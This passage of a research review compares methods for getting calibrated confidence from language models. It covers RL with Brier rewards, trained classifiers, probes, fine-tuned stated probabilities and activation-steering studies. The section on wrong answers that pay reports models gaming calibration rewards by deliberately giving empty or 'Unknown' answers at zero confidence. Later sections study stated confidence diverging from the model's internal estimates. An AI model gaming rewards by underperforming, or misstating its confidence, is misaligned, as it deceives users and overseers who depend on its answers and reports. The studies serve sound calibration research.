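Most of the difference comes from SimpleQA. Without it, the averages are nearly the same, at 0.206 for RLCR and 0.216 for the cross-entropy classifier. The small lead on GSM8K is misleading, because RLCR got 86.3% of those problems right, and predicting 86.3% for every answer would have scored 0.12.

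The two classifiers differ only in their loss, but each was well calibrated on a different dataset. The Brier-loss version had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA and 0.63 on GSM8K, while the cross-entropy version had 0.64 and 0.07. If their errors on each dataset all went in the same direction, the first gave most answers in both datasets a probability near 0.2 and the second gave them one near 0.8, so neither had learned that one dataset was much harder than the other. Trained heads have the same base-rate problem elsewhere, and which dataset it affects seems to be mostly luck.

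The advantage in ranking is better supported, since AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. RLCR had a higher AUROC than the cross-entropy classifier on all six new tasks (0.73 versus 0.57 on TriviaQA), and it matched or beat the Brier-loss classifier on all six. The difference is too consistent to dismiss, although part of it could come from the answers themselves, because the methods scored answers from different models.

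Damani and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the written analysis, the model's changing accuracy during reinforcement learning, and the use of one network for both answering and judging. The amount of data is another possible cause. RLCR sampled 32 responses to each training question, or about 640,000 graded responses for HotpotQA. A fair comparison would train a classifier on as many.

### The reasoning that the classifier did not see

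The classifier's input included the reasoning behind an answer but no analysis of the answer's weaknesses, because the correctness-trained model had not written one. The RLCR model wrote such an analysis before stating its confidence. Damani and colleagues ran two more tests that help separate the effect of the analysis from that of the reward.

In one test, they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis and state its confidence straight after the answer. In the other, they used the Brier score to reward only the correctness-trained model's analysis and confidence, leaving its reasoning and answer out of the training loss. This second test is closest to the classifier's situation, because training starts from the same answering model and doesn't directly push it to change its answers.

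| Score | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA Brier | HotpotQA ECE | New tasks Brier | New tasks ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Reward on analysis and confidence only | 62.0% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Without the analysis, RLCR's advantage disappears. The bottom three rows are nearly the same on new tasks, and the classifier is slightly ahead on HotpotQA. (A model trained from the start without an analysis might do better than one that has to skip it at the last moment.)

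Stated confidence did worst in the third row. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, compared with 0.66 for the classifier, and its Brier score was no better than that of a constant prediction. The training had corrected the average confidence, but the model's confidence still barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Damani and colleagues suspect that a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point because its outputs have become less varied. This is plausible because nearly all its stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1 before this training, so there were few lower numbers to reward, a problem that a classifier doesn't have.

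To test whether the analysis would improve the classifier, Damani and colleagues trained new classifiers on RLCR's responses, with the stated number removed, and compared them with classifiers trained on responses that contained no analysis. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but made little difference to those with 7 billion, presumably because a large classifier can find the same weaknesses from the solution alone. They ran this test only on questions like those in training. The analysis mattered most to RLCR on new tasks, so the test still needs to be run on those.

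RLCR also gave less impressive results on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. On HotpotQA, the ECE of the stated probabilities fell only from 0.36 under the correctness reward to 0.23. Their Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.24 from always stating the model's accuracy as the probability. On new tasks, the ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.17 and the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.17. The comparison didn't include a classifier.

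### A stated number against a probe

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained their model to state its confidence as a number immediately after a short answer, so extra reasoning cannot explain its results. Their main comparison was with a probe, here a small nonlinear network trained on the frozen model's activations. They trained both methods on outcomes from TriviaQA.

| Model | Probe ECE | Stated ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC |
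|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.817 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.850 | 0.879 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.019 | 0.148 | 0.798 | 0.907 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.099 | 0.130 | 0.874 | 0.893 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.030 | 0.092 | 0.869 | 0.865 |

The probe was better calibrated on all five models, though for Llama-3-8B the difference was within the margin of error. The stated number ranked answers better on four models and tied with the probe on Gemma. For Llama-3-8B, both were far better calibrated than any untrained score. Agreement among ten sampled responses, an untrained score, had an ECE of 0.113 but matched the probe's AUROC of 0.821. P(True) did much worse, with an ECE of 0.369 and an AUROC of 0.592.

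The probe was better calibrated and the stated number ranked answers better, but the two methods scored different answers. The stated number came from a prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence, while the probe scored answers from a prompt that asked only for an answer. Every model was less accurate with the answer-only prompt. Qwen-2.5-3B, which has by far the largest AUROC gap, was 25% accurate instead of 42%. Some of the stated number's lead in ranking may therefore come from differences in the mistakes each prompt produced. Running the probe on the answers from the other prompt would settle this and take little compute.

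The methods also differed in capacity. Training for the stated number changed the model through LoRA, whereas the probe used frozen activations. Kapoor and colleagues had already found that a classifier fine-tuned with LoRA can do considerably better than a frozen one, but this comparison didn't include a LoRA classifier. The table therefore shows that a fine-tuned model usually ranks trivia answers better than a probe on the original model, but not whether writing the number down contributed to the improvement.

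The same probe design transferred badly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues took the scores trained on TriviaQA and tested them on two multiple-choice exams.

| Test | Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Untrained stated number | 0.282 | 0.543 |
| CommonsenseQA | Probe | 0.482 | 0.537 |
| CommonsenseQA | Trained stated number | 0.293 | 0.639 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Untrained stated number | 0.448 | 0.508 |
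| MedQA (medical exams) | Probe | 0.210 | 0.551 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Trained stated number | 0.115 | 0.665 |

The probe's answers and the trained model's answers differed in accuracy by only about one percentage point, so this comparison is fairer than the one on trivia. The stated number clearly transferred better than the probe, but its AUROC still fell steeply, from 0.86 to 0.64 or 0.67, and the training did not improve calibration on CommonsenseQA.

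They also trained both methods on questions with several right answers, where the model gave a confidence for each answer. The ECE was 0.082 for the stated confidence and 0.112 for the probe. Elsewhere the paper gives the stated confidence an ECE of 0.106 on what appears to be the same trained model and test, which would leave almost no gap.

The probe used by Damani and colleagues did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA. It was linear and read only the last layer, after a long stretch of reasoning. The gap between this result and the 0.82 on trivia suggests that probes should not be treated as a single baseline.

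### Training the whole model or only its last layer

Li and colleagues made the most closely matched comparison between a stated number and a trained head. They compared their method, ConfTuner, with a linear layer that read the last hidden state of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. This layer had the same shape as the output layer that produces the stated number, so the two methods differed in how much of the model training could change. One version of the linear layer started from random weights and another from the model's original output-layer weights.

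The training questions came from HotpotQA. These are averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets:

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained stated number | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| Untrained P(True) | 0.669 | 0.343 |
| Linear layer, random start | 0.634 | 0.200 |
| Linear layer, original weights | 0.656 | 0.131 |
| ConfTuner | 0.674 | 0.108 |

Starting the linear layer from the original weights, rather than random ones, closed most of its gap with ConfTuner. Comparing ConfTuner only with the randomly initialized layer would have greatly overstated the advantage of stated probabilities. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to fine-tuning, which can make the last hidden state preserve more information about the model's confidence. That explanation would apply equally to a head trained together with the model.

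The P(True) row is more surprising, because training greatly improved the ranking of answers by stated probability, but only to about the level that P(True) reached with no training. On TriviaQA, P(True) was well ahead, with an AUROC of 0.775 against 0.682. P(True) was very poorly calibrated, but Platt scaling on a few hundred graded answers might have fixed that, in which case most of ConfTuner's benefit would have been available without fine-tuning.

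ConfTuner's loss is a proper scoring rule, but this didn't guarantee good calibration even on the training task. Training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.631 only to 0.421. The model was right just 29% of the time, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 71%. A trained head with a free offset would at least have learned the right average. Ministral-8B's confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps, where its AUROC was 0.515.

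The training task also mattered. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.041 to 0.231 and its AUROC fell from 0.738 to 0.655. However, the model trained on HotpotQA ranked GSM8K answers about as well as the model trained on GSM8K. Stated probabilities can therefore transfer poorly between tasks, as trained heads can.

### When a wrong answer pays

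If training rewards the confidence and can also change the answer, the size of each reward is critical. When Damani and colleagues removed the reward for correctness and left only the Brier score, accuracy fell to zero on every dataset. The model had learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made its calibration perfect.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied less extreme versions of this failure. They asked when a model can earn more reward by deliberately answering wrongly, which they call confidence reward hacking. Under each reward in the table below, a wrong answer with a confidence near 0 earns about 0, so an honest attempt is worth making only if its expected reward is higher.

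| Reward | Right 30% of the time | Right 60% | Right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

Both scores are subtracted as penalties. If the Brier term is doubled, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving up on any question where its chance of success is below 50%. With the logarithmic term, the threshold is about 65%.

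Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked the paragraphs they needed. With a reward for correctness alone, the model answered 63% of the easy questions correctly, 43% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. With a doubled Brier term, these figures were 53%, 23% and 10%. The relative drop was largest on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. In a case study, the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This could easily be missed from the calibration figures alone, because giving up on hard questions makes confidence more accurate.

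However, training doesn't reliably follow the incentive. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier term had almost no effect, although the model got only about a third of the hard ones right. On another, DeepMath-103K, accuracy fell to zero even on easy problems. The two papers also report different results with the logarithmic reward. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it and still got 59.5% on HotpotQA, while the 3-billion-parameter model of Tan and colleagues fell to 20% on easy questions of a similar kind. Damani and colleagues saw a total collapse in a toy task where most guesses were bound to be wrong. They think model size and the difficulty of the data both matter.

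When deliberately wrong answers could not increase the reward, accuracy mostly stayed close to that of correctness-only training. The one clear exception was a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, which reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. The cause is unclear, but unstable training is a plausible explanation.

Two rewards can both favour the true probability and still punish errors differently, as RLCR's reward and that hybrid do. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. With RLCR's reward, stating either 90% or 50% gives an expected reward 0.04 lower than stating 70%. With the hybrid, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% by 0.05. A model trained with the hybrid that can't find the exact probability should therefore err towards stating one that is too low. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained with rewards that penalised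 overconfidence less ended up more overconfident, even though all those rewards were highest, on average, at the true probability.

### What each method costs

A separate classifier doesn't change the model's answers, but it needs a second set of weights. In Damani and colleagues' version, that means training and running another 7-billion-parameter model. A probe takes much less compute to run because it uses activations the model has already computed, though it requires access to them.

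Stating a probability makes the response longer. On HotpotQA, RLCR responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 from the correctness-trained model. Leaving out the analysis reduced the average to 113 tokens but also eliminated the advantage over the classifier. Damani and colleagues improved the scores a little more by sampling several analyses of the same answer and averaging the confidences, which required even more text. In the other two methods, the confidence takes only a few tokens.

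The methods differ far more in the compute they need for training than in the compute they need to run. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report training each model for seven days on one A40 graphics card. ConfTuner took four minutes on four of the same cards, because it needs little data and no trial and error. RLCR needs reinforcement learning, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method does, but if a developer already plans to use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, the extra compute would come mainly from the longer responses.

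Training a model to state probabilities can also make its answers less accurate. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found no notable change in accuracy, but ConfTuner lowered it in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a small amount and at most by 5.7 percentage points. A developer can avoid this by using the trained model only to judge another model's answers. When Li and colleagues had their tuned Llama state its confidence in answers written by GPT-4o, its average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. But this requires a second model, as the large classifier does.

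## Do the trained score and the stated number use the same internal information?

After training on outcomes, a stated number and a trained classifier were often about equally good on familiar questions. This may be because both depend on the same estimate inside the model. If so, a poor stated number would mean that the model reported the estimate badly, and a probe could avoid this problem by reading the estimate directly. Other possible explanations predict different experimental results.

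| Explanation | What experiments should find |
|---|---|
| Both scores report one internal estimate | An intervention on that estimate changes both |
| The stated number distorts the estimate | The probe is better calibrated, and may also rank answers better |
| The stated number reports something else | It predicts some other behaviour better than it predicts correctness |
| Both scores track how hard a question looks | A score that sees only the question does about as well |

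More than one of these can be partly true.

### Evidence from the 2022 experiments

Lin and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned GPT-3 had learned simple rules from addition and subtraction problems, such as giving low confidence to long numbers. They trained a logistic regression on the same accuracy labels, using only the number of digits, the operator and the number format as inputs. They compared this regression and GPT-3's stated confidence with their linear probe on GPT-3 embeddings.

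As in the earlier arithmetic tables, the scores are multiplied by 100, and the limit after recalibration is the MSE minus the square of the MAD.

| Method | Multi-answer MSE | Limit after recalibration | Multiply-divide MSE | Limit after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 29.0 | 23.2 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| Regression on digits, operator and format | 29.7 | 20.0 | 17.7 | 14.3 |
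| Linear probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 22.1 | 14.0 | 12.0 |

The paper labels the first row "verbalized probability", but the figures match those of the version that stated its confidence in words. The version that stated its confidence in numbers did much better than the probe on Multi-answer and worse on Multiply-divide.

Lin and colleagues conclude that simple rules cannot fully explain the stated confidence. The Multiply-divide results support them, because the regression did worse there than a constant probability (15.3). The Multi-answer results are much weaker evidence, because the regression was only 0.7 points behind the stated words and its limit after recalibration is the lowest of the three. Digit counts may therefore have separated right answers from wrong ones just as well. GPT-3 could also have used signs of difficulty that the regression lacked.

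They also point out that 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning. Because 50 examples cover only a tiny part of the arithmetic, GPT-3 had probably learned the relevant features during pretraining. This is plausible, but those features need not be estimates of correctness. They could be simpler features, such as the length of a number, which GPT-3 could presumably already recognise.

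Lin and colleagues checked whether the stated confidence repeated the answer logit by comparing the two scores' errors across the Multiply-divide sub-tasks, and found only a moderate correlation. This is indirect evidence that the scores use different information, since two scores based on the same information can have different errors if their scales differ.

Lin and colleagues tentatively infer that GPT-3 was expressing uncertainty that it already had. This matters because they consider a model honest only if it communicates its internal states without misrepresenting them. They acknowledge that good calibration would not prove honesty, because a model could achieve it by imitating a well-calibrated person.

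The 2022 evidence on trained heads is the model swap by Kadavath and colleagues, in which P(IK) was only about 6 percentage points higher on questions a model could answer itself than on questions only the other model could answer. The test may have understated self-knowledge, because the models shared an architecture and much of their training text and so may have had similar gaps in their knowledge. One model had trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the other on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The test did not include stated numbers.

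### A probe and a stated number on the same forecasts

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared both kinds of score on questions about news events, such as which court would hold a particular hearing. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting with reinforcement learning on automatically checked outcomes. Most prompts contained five news articles. The prompts also included a statement that the model's reward would depend on the Brier score of its probability, so the stated number had probably been trained too.

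Sarfati and colleagues froze the model and trained the probe on activations from layer 21 of 36 to predict whether each answer would be right. They tested the probe on ten responses to each of 302 new questions, and then on questions from two other news sources.

| Score | AUROC, main test | ECE, main test | ECE, Sky Sports | ECE, Al Jazeera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.756 | 0.044 | 0.064 | 0.140 |
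| Stated number | 0.758 | 0.093 | 0.089 | 0.178 |

On the main test, the scores ranked answers almost equally well, but the stated number had about twice the calibration error. It was nearly calibrated below 50% and much too high above that. Answers with a stated probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. This is what one would expect if the stated number distorted the scale of a good estimate. (The probe may have had a slight advantage, because Sarfati and colleagues seem to have chosen it from 756 combinations of layer, position and design after seeing results on the test questions.)

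On the Al Jazeera questions, the stated number's AUROC fell to 0.587, so it ranked answers poorly as well as being badly scaled. Recalibration could not have fixed the ranking.

Equal AUROCs also don't show that two scores contain the same information. Suppose two scores rank four answers, with 4 as the highest rank.

| Answer | Rank under score A | Rank under score B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First right answer | 4 | 2 | 6 |
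| Second right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First wrong answer | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second wrong answer | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each score orders three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. Their sum has an AUROC of 1 because they make different mistakes. Combining the probe with the stated number in the same way would show how much their information overlaps. If the combination ranks forecasts no better than either score alone, the two scores probably share most of their information.

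Sarfati and colleagues repeated the test on two frozen models from Zhipu AI that had no special training in forecasting, and got a different result.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Here the probe also ranked answers better. Part of its lead may have come from reading a draft answer or a probability already present in the reasoning. When Sarfati and colleagues excluded such responses, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with a 95% interval that included zero, and 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with an interval well above zero. GLM-4.5-Air's stated number therefore seems not to reflect some information available in its activations. Training may have closed this gap for the Eternis model, but the comparison involves different models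 and slightly different prompts.

### Could both scores be measuring difficulty?

The forecasting study contains strong hints that the scores were largely detecting whether the articles in the prompt contained a likely answer. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right on 86% to 94% of the questions when an article contained the answer, and on only 26% to 33% when none did, so a score could do well from that information alone.

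A probe that used only the prompt, before any reasoning, ranked forecasts as well as the stated number did, with an AUROC of about 0.76. It did so even though, like P(IK), it cannot distinguish between two responses to the same question.

The stated number also depended mostly on the prompt. Sarfati and colleagues had a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer with its reasoning left empty. Its average confidence on each question had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its confidence after normal reasoning. Its most common answer was the same in both conditions for 67% of the questions.

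In another experiment, the researchers removed one article at a time or inserted a misleading one, then measured how far the probe's score and the stated probability moved. Over 1,792 such changes, the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the shifts went in the same direction in 84% of cases. This is the study's best evidence that the two measures share a source. But removing an article can make a question harder, which would shift both measures even if they came from separate estimates of difficulty.

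### Where the stated number comes from

A correlation between two scores cannot show how a model produces either of them, so Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, changed activations inside a model and measured the effect on its stated confidence. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia. The prompt contained the question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence category.

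Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In one experiment, researchers replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other questions, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations only at the line break after the answer brought back part of the original confidence, but restoring them only at the next token had almost no effect.

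That result could mean the line break stored the answer's content rather than a confidence. To check, the researchers moved its activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence for a high-confidence one, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence question had no comparable effect.

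Finally, they selectively blocked the model's attention, the mechanism through which one token draws on earlier ones. Blocking attention from the position that produced the confidence to the question or answer changed the first token of the stated confidence in only about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. Blocking that position's attention to the line break changed the token in about 21% of cases. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer had a similar effect, but in earlier layers. The information apparently goes from the answer to the line break, and from there to the stated confidence.

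The activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a confidence, because a token can only draw on what precedes it. Gemma must therefore have computed something relevant before the request. Results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B and, with some differences, in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. All the effects were partial, so the line break is probably not the only route.

A trained head could read the same position, and probes there did predict correctness. The stated confidence had much less in common with the answer logit. Changing the activations that produce the answer's first logits, at the token just before the answer, had no effect on the stated confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

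Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a richer evaluation of the answer than token probabilities provide. However, the additional information isn't necessarily about correctness. In their main setup, stated confidence was worse at separating correct from incorrect answers (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (0.75).

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

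*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines whether the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B represent accuracy and stated confidence in the same way. One linear probe predicted how often a model answered a question correctly over 50 attempts. Another predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate a question without solving it.

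Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions $w_a$ and $w_c$ is

$$\cos(w_a, w_c) = \frac{w_a \cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a \rVert\,\lVert w_c \rVert}$$

In Qwen, one probe predicted the model's accuracy on new questions with an $R^2$ of up to 0.55, and another predicted its stated confidence with an $R^2$ of up to 0.85. But the cosine between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has a usable estimate of its accuracy but fails to report it.

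A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it sounds. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations per token, and two random directions in a space of that size have a typical cosine of about 0.017. Orthogonal probes can also have identical outputs. Suppose two activations always have the same value, and one probe reads only the first while the other reads only the second. Their cosine is 0, yet they always agree. What matters is how the outputs vary together, which also depends on $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the activations $h$:

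$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_a \cdot h,\; w_c \cdot h) = w_a^{\top}\,\Sigma\, w_c$$

Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions for each quantity, because comparing two directions was not enough. Removing the ten accuracy directions left 96% to 99% of the $R^2$ for stated confidence. Removing the ten confidence directions left 72% to 96% of the $R^2$ for accuracy. As a control, removing a quantity's own ten directions reduced its $R^2$ to about zero. This is much better evidence that the two are largely separate, although the 72% figure is consistent with some overlap.

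The relationship also depended on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar defined each direction as the difference between average activations for high and low values, the cosine reached 0.26 with a prompt that asked only for a confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt that asked for both a confidence and a solution. That prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change in activations must therefore have come from the request for a solution rather than from the reasoning itself, which makes their term for the effect, "reasoning contamination", doubtful.

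### Steering the stated number towards the probe

Miao and Ungar then used the separation to correct the stated number. To find a direction that controlled it, they first asked for confidence on the same question with 11 different instructions, some urging caution and others self-assurance. They used the average difference between the high- and low-confidence activations as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. For Llama on mathematics, average stated confidence went from 18% with strong negative steering to 86% with strong positive steering.

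The full method first uses a probe to predict the model's accuracy on the question from the prompt, and recalibrates the prediction with isotonic regression. A program then looks up how much steering makes the stated confidence match that prediction on average, and applies it while the model states a number. On mathematics, this reduced the ECE from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen.

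These results show that the steering works, but not that the model has started to use its own estimate of accuracy. The probe supplies the number, and steering makes the model repeat it. A program could print the probe's number directly, but the paper's main comparison does not include that option. The final score was an average over 50 steered replies, so a single reply may be less accurate.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also calls poor stated confidence a "readout failure". It cites models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while probes on the same questions had AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking a model to reflect its internal probabilities does not by itself make its stated confidence follow them.

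### Confidence as willingness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that the stated number reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer more than the answer's accuracy. In the experiment, models answered questions and stated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know".

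In four models without reasoning, a stated confidence category predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 AUROC. The difference was 0.20 for a stated number and only about 0.02 for the probability of the chosen option. When Kumaran used all three scores together to predict correctness, the option probability accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation. The stated scores typically added only about 2% beyond what the option probability explained.

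Noise could explain part of this. If a model declines whenever a noisy estimate of correctness falls below some threshold, the estimate will predict that choice better than it predicts correctness, even though it only estimates correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that the option probability could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would decline, but was close to chance at predicting correctness. In Gemma, the activations after the answer also had roughly orthogonal directions for correctness and for the later choice, which fits Miao and Ungar's results.

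Kumaran's comparison used the probability of an answer option, which is a logit-based score, so it doesn't directly test a trained head. His explanation also applies best to models not trained on outcomes. A reward based on the Brier score favors stated numbers that match the model's accuracy, whatever those numbers reflected before.

### What a successful probe does not show

A probe may predict correctness from information that the model never uses. Kumaran and colleagues found that probes on Gemma could predict both correctness and stated confidence from the activations at the token after the line break, but changing those activations had no effect on the stated confidence.

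The probe may also do much of the computation behind its score. The forecasting probe used more than 500,000 weights, trained on tens of thousands of graded answers, to combine activations from many tokens. The model had no direct access to what the probe learned from those grades, so the evidence does not show that the model "knew" the right probability but did not state it. The probe's score often moved when removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector" for this reason, but an incomplete explanation is not a lie, and the training labels recorded whether answers were right, not whether the model was deceptive.

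*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting a model's internal state from predicting what the model will do. Its probes detected whether a computation was using corrupted input as the model worked through a chain of steps.

Interventions can give stronger evidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer questions when steered towards higher confidence and more when steered towards lower confidence. Some internal confidence signal therefore affects what the model does. But the steering direction came from the model's preference for answering over declining, on questions it had answered correctly, so it may not be the direction a correctness probe uses.

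A more direct test would change activations along the probe's direction and measure whether the stated number and the decision to decline both change accordingly. It should compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the question's difficulty cannot explain the result. If the number and the decision both changed, the probe would be detecting something the model uses. If neither changed, the probe could still be a good source of confidence scores, but it would not be evidence of what the model believes.
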